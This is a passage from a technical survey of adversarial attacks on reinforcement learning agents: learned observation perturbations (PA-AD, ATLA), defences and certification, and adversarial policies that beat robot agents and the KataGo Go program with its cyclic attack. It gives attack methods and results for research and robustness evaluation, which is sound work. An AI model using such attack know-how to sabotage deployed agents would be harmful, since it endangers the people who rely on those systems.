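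Fixing such a policy requires the agent to behave differently, for example by keeping further from traps or by using memory to notice observations that are inconsistent with each other. Making the network smoother or more accurate won't fix it. Zhang and colleagues tested the use of memory by holding the adversary fixed and computing the agent's best response with memory. The resulting controller had eight internal states and earned almost the full reward. But it was computed against one adversary, and a new adversary computed against this controller might defeat it.

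McMahan and colleagues give an example in which an agent can avoid an attack by changing its route. The agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid with lava in some squares, and the attacker can act only in two corner regions. The agent's original route goes through one of these regions. It earns 3 without an attack and −100 when the attacker falsifies the agent's position. Another route passes between the two regions, where the attacker cannot act, and also earns 3. The original policy is optimal by the usual standard, but it takes an unnecessary risk.

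In a real agent, the two kinds of failure are harder to separate. Zhang and colleagues think that Atari agents are vulnerable mainly because of their networks. Simulated robots receive short lists of positions and speeds, so errors in the policy itself may matter more there. An adversary trained against such a robot can exploit both weaknesses, and the loss of return isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

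### Training an adversary

For anything larger than a gridworld, nobody can list all the states and solve the Bellman equation. But because the attacker's problem is a reinforcement learning problem, the attacker can use the same algorithms that trained the victim. Zhang and colleagues represent the adversary as a neural network and train it with PPO:

1. Give the adversary's network the true state $s$, and let it output a perturbation $\Delta$.
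2. Trim $s + \Delta$ to the budget. For the infinity norm, this means limiting each number to within $\epsilon$ of its true value.
3. Give the result to the victim, and let the victim act.
4. Record the true state, the perturbation, the next state and the negative of the victim's reward.
5. After a batch of steps, update the adversary with PPO, and repeat with the same victim.

This is a black-box attack, but it still requires a lot of access. The attacker must know the true state and the victim's reward, and must run the victim for many episodes while learning. An evaluator testing an agent in a simulator has all of this access, but someone trying to attack a robot in a factory probably doesn't.

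Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary PPO agents on four simulated MuJoCo robots. Each figure in the table is an average return over 50 episodes. The attack using a newly trained Q-function is the one from their 2020 paper that did the most damage to the robots described earlier.

| Robot and budget | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Newly trained Q | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
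| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

These robots earn reward for moving forward. The best earlier attack made Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, almost stop, so they finished with a small positive return. The learned adversary made them run backwards. A gradient attack with a good Q-function can find an action that is bad at the current step, but making a robot run backwards takes a coordinated series of false observations, which an adversary can learn by trial and error.

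The advantage was much smaller on Hopper and Walker2d. Episodes for these robots normally end when they fall over, so an attack that quickly knocks them down leaves little reward for a better attack to remove. The comparison also favored the trained adversaries, because Zhang and colleagues reported the most damaging of 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings for each victim, but chose the best Q-function from only 30. More attempts give a lower minimum even if the method is no better, which could explain part of the 250-point difference on Walker2d but is unlikely to explain differences of more than 1,100 points on Ant and HalfCheetah.

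Memory alone did not protect the victims. Zhang and colleagues also trained PPO agents with recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and gave their adversaries recurrent networks too. The strongest attack reduced these agents' return to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah. Russo and Proutiere had found a clearer benefit in the discrete version of Mountain Car, where a DQN agent with memory lost 16.8% of its return, compared with 49.9% for one without. However, they had trained only one agent with memory for each task. Neither group exposed its recurrent agents to attacks during training, so training gave them no incentive to rely less on their observations.

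### What "optimal" means for a trained adversary

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing a trained adversary, because the theorem guarantees that a worst-case adversary exists but not that PPO will find it. The network may be unable to represent the best attack, or training may settle on a weaker one. The result depended on settings such as the learning rate, so they needed many adversaries for each victim.

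Their own results show that some of the trained adversaries were not optimal. They compared attacks on 28 combinations of robot and training method, and in five of them the older attack with a newly trained Q-function did more damage. An optimal adversary would always do at least as much damage as the older attack. In one of the five cases, the return of the recurrent PPO agent on Walker2d fell to 1,259 under the older attack but only to 1,523 under the learned adversary. The other four involved victims trained to resist attacks, which suggests that learned adversaries are least reliable against such agents, where a strong test matters most.

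The return under a trained adversary is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case return. If the best adversary found reduces an Ant agent to −872, the worst case is −872 or lower. When an agent keeps a high return, an evaluator can't tell from that figure alone whether the agent is robust or the adversary learned badly. The safest practice is to run several different attacks and report the lowest return, as Zhang and colleagues did.

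A proof can supply the missing lower limit. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that no perturbation within the budget would change any action of a specially trained Pong agent in the test episodes. They considered it impossible to guarantee a return for most tasks, because the effects of a changed action are too complicated to follow. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes how to compute such guarantees when the agent acts on observations with added random noise and the attacker has a single budget for the whole episode. These guarantees can't be compared directly with the results on Ant or HalfCheetah, where the attacker could use the full budget at every step.

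The worst case also depends on the set $B(s)$. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that defences based on diffusion models, which generate realistic data by removing noise step by step, can withstand norm-limited perturbations even when $\epsilon$ is large. That result does not cover changes outside the norm limit, such as a sticker on an object. Because the victim is now the policy together with its defence, an evaluator also needs to train a new adversary against the combination.

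### The cost of attacking images

A learned adversary has to choose a number for every input it can change, which means 11 numbers for Hopper, 111 for Ant and 28,224 for the Atari agents described earlier. Learning by trial and error becomes far less efficient as the number of possible actions grows. Even an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states would be too slow here, because there are so many states. A single 8-bit Atari frame can take about $10^{17,000}$ forms. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that training an adversary directly may become intractable when the state space is large, even though the method can in principle find the optimal attack.

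Russo and Proutiere avoided the problem in Pong by describing each picture with four numbers, the heights of the two paddles and the two coordinates of the ball. At each step, their adversary could change one of these numbers by one pixel, for example by drawing a paddle slightly too high. That left few enough choices to train the adversary with DQN. After 500 episodes of training, the adversary had lowered the victim's score from perfect to close to the lowest possible.

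This adversary is at best optimal among attacks that move one object by one pixel. Moving a paddle changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it would exceed the small infinity-norm limits used in other Atari attacks. A less visible pattern spread over the whole picture might do as much damage, but the adversary can't produce it. The method also needs a game with a simple description, such as Pong, which has only three moving objects. A driving agent's camera image can't be reduced to four numbers.

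Far-sighted attacks on images are not always worth the extra effort. The PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues used in 2020 reduced an ordinary DQN agent to the lowest possible scores in Pong and Freeway, so the worst-case adversary could not have done better. In Bank Heist, the same attack left the agent with about 4% of its usual return, so planning ahead could have removed at most that 4%.

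## Stronger attacks and agents trained to resist them

Sun and colleagues described observation attacks as changes of policy and used that idea to build an attack that is practical on images. In their method, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), a trained network called the director chooses a direction in which to change the victim's behaviour. A calculation called the actor then finds the false observation that changes it most in that direction.

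### Searching over actions instead of images

Suppose the victim in Pong chooses "down", "stay" and "up" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The director might output the direction (−1, 0, 1), which means moving probability from "down" to "up". The actor searches the observations within the budget for the one that moves the probabilities furthest that way, perhaps to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Training repeats these steps:

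1. The director receives the true state and outputs a direction.
2. The actor uses the gradients of the victim's network to compute a false observation.
3. The victim acts on the false observation, and the environment moves to its next state.
4. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward and updates its policy.

If the victim always takes its highest-scoring action, the director picks a target action, and the actor tries to raise that action's score above all the others. For a robot, the director picks a set of target joint forces, and the actor looks for the observation that brings the victim's output closest to them.

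The director still has to process the whole image, but its output is small. In Pong, it chooses among six actions, while the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues has to set 28,224 pixel changes. An attacker who tries six actions soon learns which ones lose points. Random pixel changes almost never affect the game, so an adversary that starts with them gets little information about what to try next. The actor avoids this problem because it uses the gradient to determine how each pixel affects the victim's choice. Zhang and colleagues' method would be more efficient in a task with far more actions than states.

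The actor always pushes as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one worst-case adversary does the same, so the director can ignore smaller changes. Their proof uses the fact that, if the victim's behaviour in all other states stays fixed, moving its action probabilities in a straight line in one state makes the return rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same. If a small push reduces the return, a larger push in the same direction therefore reduces it at least as much.

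Their main theorem says that nothing is lost by dividing the problem. Write $\nu^*$ for an optimal director and $g$ for the actor. Then the combined attack

$$h^*(s) = g(\nu^*(s), s)$$

is a worst-case adversary, for any fixed victim and any budget. This is easiest to see for a victim with a deterministic policy. Whatever action the worst-case adversary would induce in a given state, the director can name it, and the actor can find an observation that produces it.

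The theorem assumes that the attacker has the victim's network and that the director and the actor both solve their problems exactly. In the experiments on ordinary Atari agents, the actor took a single FGSM step. For victims that sample their actions, the actor maximised a weighted sum of the distance moved and the agreement with the requested direction, which is an approximation. The director learned by reinforcement learning and could converge to a poor strategy. An attacker without the victim's network could train a substitute and hope the perturbations transfer, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

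### Results on ordinary agents

Sun and colleagues trained the director and the older learned adversary for the same number of steps. The table shows average returns of DQN agents over 1,000 episodes. The gradient attack is the most damaging of those they tried on each game.

| Game and budget | No attack | Best gradient attack | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
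| Boxing, 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Road Runner, 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

After five million frames of training, the older learned adversary did little more damage than random noise in any of these games, though it might learn to attack images with longer training. PA-AD made the Pong agent lose every point with changes of about a twentieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. But in Seaquest, it did no better than a gradient attack that needs no training.

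Sun and colleagues suggest that such tiny changes work because of how DQN agents learn. Training pushes an image classifier to score the correct label much higher than the others. A DQN agent instead learns to estimate Q-values accurately, so two almost equally good actions get similar scores, and a small perturbation can reverse their order.

PA-AD was stronger than the older learned adversary on three of the simulated robots. It reduced the ordinary PPO agent's return to −2,580 on Ant (against −872 for the learned adversary), 160 on Hopper (against 636) and 804 on Walker2d (against 1,086). On HalfCheetah, the learned adversary reduced the return to −660 and PA-AD only to −356, so PA-AD did not find the best attack there, despite the theorem.

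PA-AD was also easier to train. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings for each method. With the older attack, only one combination brought the agent's return below 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. With PA-AD, about a fifth brought it below 2,000. An evaluator who tries only a few settings is therefore much more likely to mistake a vulnerable agent for a robust one when using the older attack.

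### Imitating the worst policy

Qiaoben and colleagues also separated the choice of behaviour from the search for an observation, but they trained the first part without the victim. Their attack has two stages:

1. Train a "deceptive" policy in the victim's environment to collect as little reward as possible.
2. At each step, use PGD to find the observation that makes the victim's action probabilities most similar to the deceptive policy's.

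The deceptive policy learns disastrous behavior, such as running backwards, and the perturbations make the victim copy it. Pattanaik and colleagues had used the victim's own Q-values, which are estimated as if the victim will act well after the current step. The two-stage attack is instead planned as if the victim will keep behaving badly, which is more realistic when the attacker perturbs every step.

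On Ant, with a budget of 0.15, the two-stage attack reduced the return to −841, compared with −493 for the learned adversary in the same experiment. But Zhang and colleagues had reached −872 with their own adversary at the same budget, so the two-stage attack may look stronger only because it was compared with a weaker copy of theirs. The learned adversary was stronger on HalfCheetah (−658 against −315), while the two-stage attack was stronger on Hopper (112 against 637) and Walker2d. In the Atari game Space Invaders, the two-stage attack reduced a DQN agent's score from 509 to 0, and the best of the other attacks reduced it to 80.

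The deceptive policy can be a bad target because its training doesn't account for what the attacker can make the victim do. Suppose the lowest possible return requires ten unusual actions in a row, but the attacker's budget can induce only six. The victim may then earn a higher return than if the attacker had aimed for a more modest failure. PA-AD's director learns from the victim's actual responses, so it can avoid actions that the actor can't induce.

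Sun and colleagues prove that aiming for the worst action can fail even in a single decision. For example, a victim chooses actions worth 10, 1 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the attacker can move 0.2 of the probability to the worst action. Taking it from the best action lowers the victim's average value by 2.0, but taking it from the middle one lowers it by only 0.2. An attack that maximizes only the worst action's probability could make either change, because both raise that probability to 0.3.

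### Penalising changes between nearby observations

An attacker can do nothing to a policy that responds in the same way to every observation within the budget. Zhang and colleagues based a defence on this fact in 2020. Write $V_\pi(s)$ for the policy's normal value in state $s$ and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ for its value under the worst-case adversary. They proved that

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

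$$\text{with} \quad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

Here $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The left side is the largest loss of return that any attack can cause, so making the policy smoother lowers the limit on that loss. Because $\alpha$ is so large, the bound rarely guarantees a useful return, but it gives a reason to train for smoothness.

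For PPO agents, the method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} (\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s))$$

The maximal action difference attack maximises this same expression. During training, the defender finds the observation that would change the action most, then adjusts the network to make that change smaller.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the maximum in two ways. The first is to search for it with noisy gradient steps, as an attacker would, but this may miss the most harmful observation. The second is convex relaxation, which replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with simpler upper and lower limits. The result is never smaller than the true maximum, so reducing it far enough also limits every attack the search misses.

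The smoothness penalty's effect on returns without an attack varies by task. On HalfCheetah, the penalised agent scored only 3,632 without an attack, compared with 7,117 for an ordinary agent, though it still scored 3,028 under the learned adversary. On Humanoid, the penalty raised the return without an attack from 5,271 to as much as 6,624. On Hopper, a very strong penalty reduced it to 1,436, less than half its usual level. The penalty discourages sharp responses to small changes, which good control sometimes requires.

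### Training with an adversary

A more direct defence is to attack the agent while it learns. Early versions used gradient attacks and often failed. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a Hopper agent during half of its training, it earned a reward of only 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. A DQN agent trained on attacked Pong frames still lost every point under PGD. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) also describes the robustness gains from early attempts on Atari as limited.

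In 2021, Zhang and colleagues replaced the gradient attack with their learned adversary. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), starts with an untrained agent and an untrained adversary:

1. Keep the adversary fixed, collect episodes in which the agent sees its false observations, and update the agent with PPO.
2. Keep the agent fixed, collect new episodes, and update the adversary with PPO to reduce the agent's reward.
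3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

As the agent learns to resist one attack, the adversary looks for another. The agent has to learn from the false observations throughout, because training it on the true states instead gave worse results.

They also gave the agent a memory, using a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. If a robot's reported position suddenly jumps, for example, an agent with a memory of the previous position can discount the new one.

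The table separates the effects of memory, the learned adversary and the smoothness penalty. "Worst" is the lowest average return under six types of attack. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 | 4,472 | 1,086 |
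| Memory only | 5,696 | −513 | 2,785 | 1,259 |
| Penalty only | 4,292 | 2,511 | 4,487 | 2,908 |
| Adversary only | 4,894 | 33 | 3,138 | 2,213 |
| Adversary and memory | 5,612 | 716 | 3,920 | 3,219 |
| Adversary, memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 3,842 | 3,239 |

On Ant, training against an adversary helped little without the penalty. On Walker2d, the adversary and memory together did better than the penalty alone, and adding the penalty to them made almost no difference. One possible reason is that an observation has 111 numbers on Ant but only 17 on Walker2d. An adversary that has to learn 111 perturbations may be too weak during training for the agent to learn much from it, while the penalty uses gradients and doesn't depend on how well an adversary learns.

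### Ant under successive attacks

Sun and colleagues then attacked the defended agents with PA-AD. They also trained new agents by the alternating method, with PA-AD as the adversary. The table shows results for four Ant agents under attacks with a budget of 0.15. The "ATLA" agent is the version with memory and the smoothness penalty.

| Training | No attack | Maximal action difference | Newly trained Q | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
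|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Trained against PA-AD | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

PA-AD made the robot run backwards and reduced the penalised agent's return to −1,296, so the agent's worst case at that budget is −1,296 or lower. An evaluator in 2020 who used only the maximal action difference attack would have concluded that the same agent was immune at the same budget. The attack with a newly trained Q-function reduced its return by a fifth, and the learned adversary reduced it by about two fifths.

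The ATLA agent kept 70% of its return against the kind of adversary used in its training, but lost 96% to an attack it was not trained against. The last agent's return of 2,986 was measured under the attack used in its own training, so it is comparable to the ATLA agent's 3,765, not to the ATLA agent's 220. It is still the best result in the table because the agent withstood every attack tried on it, although nobody had yet built an attack specifically to defeat it.

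The results on Hopper also suggest that agents adapt to the attacks they train against. The agent trained against PA-AD earned a return of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the older learned adversary. The ATLA agent did better than that under the older attack, earning 1,772, but earned only 1,232 under PA-AD. Training against the stronger attack raised the lowest return but protected the agent less well against weaker attacks.

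Sun and colleagues rank the agents by their average return across attacks, which can hide an agent's failure under a single attack. The penalised Ant agent averages 2,855, even though one of the five attacks made it run backwards. An attacker would choose that attack. The average also rises when an evaluator adds weak attacks.

Defences for image classifiers had already failed in this way. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cite work in which stronger attacks broke 13 defences recently presented at leading conferences. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that training should use calculated limits on what any perturbation can do, instead of the perturbations that one attack finds.

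### Bounds that cover every attack

The RADIAL method calculates a range that each of a network's outputs must stay within under any perturbation in the budget. It does this with interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for every input and works out the resulting ranges layer by layer. The calculation is fast but often gives ranges wider than the true ones.

If the lowest possible Q-value of the preferred action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action, no perturbation can change the agent's choice. Otherwise the ranges overlap, and RADIAL penalises the overlap. For a DQN agent that took action $a$, the penalty for each alternative $y$ is

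$$\big[Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big] \times \max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \eta\big)$$

where the bars mark the upper and lower limits and the margin $\eta$ is half the gap between the two Q-values. The penalty is zero if $y$ has the higher Q-value.

Suppose "down" has a Q-value of 1.0 and a lower limit of 0.7. "Stay" has a Q-value of 0.9 and an upper limit of 1.2, so its penalty is 0.1 × (1.2 − 0.7 + 0.05), or about 0.06. "Up" has a Q-value of −1.0 and an upper limit of 0.8, so its penalty is 2.0 × (0.8 − 0.7 + 1.0) = 2.2. Training therefore concentrates on preventing the agent from choosing "up", the much worse action, even though the attacker can raise the Q-value of "stay" higher than that of "up".

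Oikarinen and colleagues also use these limits to test a trained agent. At each step, they list the actions the limits allow an attacker to induce, take the one the policy ranks lowest, and continue from the resulting state. They call the final score the greedy worst-case reward. It doesn't depend on any particular attack, but it isn't a guarantee. The score can be too low if the limits are loose enough to include actions that no real perturbation would produce. It can also be too high, because taking the worst action at each step can miss an action that looks harmless but leads to disaster later.

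**Certified actions.** Zhang and colleagues used similar limits to measure the share of actions in test episodes that no perturbation of up to 1/255 could change. For DQN agents trained with a convex-relaxation penalty, the share was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in Bank Heist and 47.5% in Road Runner. A Pong agent trained with a PGD-based penalty also kept its perfect score under a PGD attack, even though none of its actions could be certified.

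When every action in an episode is certified, the return is too, because the attacker can't change any of the actions. The return isn't guaranteed if only 98.4% of actions are certified, because one changed action may lead to states that the test never reached, where that percentage no longer applies. Oikarinen and colleagues don't call their method a "certified defence" because it can't certify how the agent will behave on unseen data.

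PA-AD provided an independent test of these agents. With a budget of 1/255, it did not lower the Bank Heist agent's return, but it reduced the Road Runner agent's from 46,440 to 38,652. With a budget of 3/255, it reduced the return of a RADIAL DQN agent in Road Runner from 39,102 to 1,366, far below the 9,808 the agent scored under the best gradient attack. The return of a RADIAL agent trained with A3C fell only slightly, from 30,854 to 29,768. Among the defences that survived PA-AD, those with nearly complete certificates lost the least.

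These Atari tasks were easier to defend than the usual versions. Sun and colleagues note that the agents received one frame instead of four, and that the penalised agents also had fewer actions to choose from. In the standard version of Bank Heist, an A2C agent trained against PA-AD kept 862 of its 1,076 points under attack at 1/255, and an agent trained with the smoothness penalty kept 836 of 1,029. The ordinary agent fell from 1,228 to 436.

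Other researchers try to certify a policy's performance directly, with theoretical guarantees. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* reviews these methods separately from defences that rely on training alone.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests of the same defences have produced very different figures. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) compares defended PPO agents under six attacks, including PA-AD. WocaR-PPO, one of the methods in its comparison, estimates the agent's worst-case value during training. The Ant results, again with a budget of 0.15, were:

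| Training | No attack | Newly trained Q | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 5,367 | 4,396 | 4,227 | 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 4,358 | 3,742 | 2,364 | 3,261 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,069 | 3,176 | 1,868 | 1,830 |

In this test, the penalised agent still earned a return of 2,355 under PA-AD, while the one attacked in 2021 fell to −1,296. The newer agent also earned about 1,000 more without an attack, so better training may have made it more robust, or the newer adversaries may have been weaker. These explanations can't be separated using the returns alone, but attacking both agents with the same set of adversaries could show the difference.

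No attack was always the strongest. PA-AD did the most damage to the penalised agent on Ant, while the learned adversary did the most to the RADIAL agent. On Hopper, the learned adversary reduced an ordinary PPO agent to 79 and PA-AD only to 823, the reverse of their order in 2021. The attack with a newly trained Q-function, the oldest of the three, did the most damage to WocaR-PPO on Hopper. Replacing an old attack with a newer one can therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

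*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* points to a weakness of alternating training. The adversary learns from episodes with the current agent, but that agent keeps changing, so the agent can finish training without ever facing an attacker fully trained against it. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* mentions a 2024 framework that updates the agent and the adversary at different speeds to make the training converge.

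The largest of these evaluations is in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies combinations of penalties and methods that impose smoothness as a constraint. The evaluators tested each defence on each MuJoCo task against 2,328 attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 learned adversaries and 432 with newly trained Q-functions. They ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes and reported the lowest return across the three types. One such test takes about 1,382 processor-hours, or 58 days on a single processor.

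In 2021, Sun and colleagues used the strongest of 50 PA-AD adversaries for each robot. A larger search can only lower the minimum return, so a defence that keeps a return of 3,000 against the strongest of 2,328 attackers has passed a harder test than one that keeps the same return against the strongest of 50. But all three types of attack date from 2020 and 2021, and the learned adversaries and PA-AD were both trained with PPO. A newer type of attack or another training algorithm could lower the returns further.

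## Attacking through the behaviour of another agent

An attacker who can't reach a robot's sensors or motors may still be able to send another robot into the same room. An adversarial policy controls this second agent and is trained to make the first one, the victim, fail. It does so by behaving in ways that the victim handles badly, while the victim's observations remain accurate and its commands arrive unchanged. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Policies*, using road traffic as an example. Pedestrians and other drivers can affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but they can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

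In this attack, the rules of the game or the laws of physics, rather than a budget $\epsilon$, limit what the adversary can do. The attacker can train the adversary by reinforcement learning against a fixed victim, as Zhang and colleagues did to produce false observations, but here the adversary's actions are ordinary moves.

An opponent can also win by playing better overall, which reveals no particular weakness in the victim. One way to distinguish this from exploiting a weakness is to look for a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary.

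### Robots that lose to a fallen opponent

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies for two-player contests between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a line and another humanoid tries to block it. The other contests were a football penalty and two kinds of sumo, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". The victims had learned by self-play, competing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. The adversaries trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the time steps used to train the victims. They could play against the victim as often as they liked but had no access to its parameters.

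In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without touching it. To test whether observing the adversary caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing the adversary's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
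|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner did worse against a normal blocker but almost always beat the adversary. The adversary was therefore not good at blocking and did not physically obstruct the runner.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result either. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of contests in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. Gleave and colleagues also measured how closely the victim network's activations (the values it computes internally) resembled those from play against a normal opponent. The adversary's activations were the least typical, but the random opponent's were only slightly more typical, so unusual activations can't be the whole cause of the victim's failure.

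In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of contests, less often than ordinary opponents did. It was much weaker in ant sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an ant's observation includes only 15 numbers describing the adversary's joints, compared with 24 in a humanoid's. But an ant also has four legs and is probably harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the observation's size.

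Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's success to about 10%, but the runner could no longer handle a normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly avoided this problem. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. They won by lying where the runner would trip over them, which suggests that retraining had made the runner harder to confuse.

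### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so a better policy might not have had this weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search explores the positions that might follow. How well it plays depends largely on the amount of search, counted in "visits" per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

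The attacker could run KataGo's network on any board position but couldn't see its weights. The adversary trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, first an early version and then stronger ones that used more search. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the scoring rules gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. Wang and colleagues fixed this by forbidding KataGo from passing when this could still change the result. After that change, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

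A second adversary, trained against the corrected program, found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

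Amateur players can beat the cyclic adversary, even though training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

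### Defending Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, a new network using just 32 visits could beat the original adversary in all 50 games. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks and tried two other defences. The table combines their results with the earlier ones from Wang and colleagues. Except in the first row, each adversary had trained against the exact victim it faced.

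| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
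| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to recapture one, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. The attack is less effective when KataGo searches more, but it shows that KataGo has a weakness besides rings of stones.

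For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a victim to beat the latest adversary and an adversary to beat the new victim. At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the victim, still beat the final victim at 512 visits. It won only 4% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits, so the defence made deep-searching victims harder to attack. The successful attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. The victims had to learn to stop these versions almost one by one, although a human finds them all about equally easy to stop.

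KataGo's developer had suggested that the network's architecture might make it vulnerable to cyclic attacks. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it may misjudge a group that stretches across it. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, but the one that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to cyclic attacks. This leaves self-play as a likely cause, since a program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter attacks on ring-shaped groups.

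In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues reported better results from a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They played 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The cyclic adversary succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But they used the original adversary without training it against the new network, and KataGo's first defence had also passed that kind of test.

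KataGo began switching its training games to transformer networks in August 2026, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. Greater playing strength didn't protect earlier versions, and using a transformer wasn't enough to protect the program that Tseng and colleagues built. The new networks can't be called robust until they withstand adversaries trained specifically against them.

### A hostile teammate

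An adversary in a contest only has to beat its opponent, but an attacker who controls one member of a cooperative team can do harm by misleading the others. Li, Guo and colleagues developed adversarial minority influence (AMI) to do this in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. The controlled agent earns a reward when the team fails, plus a bonus for influencing its teammates' actions.

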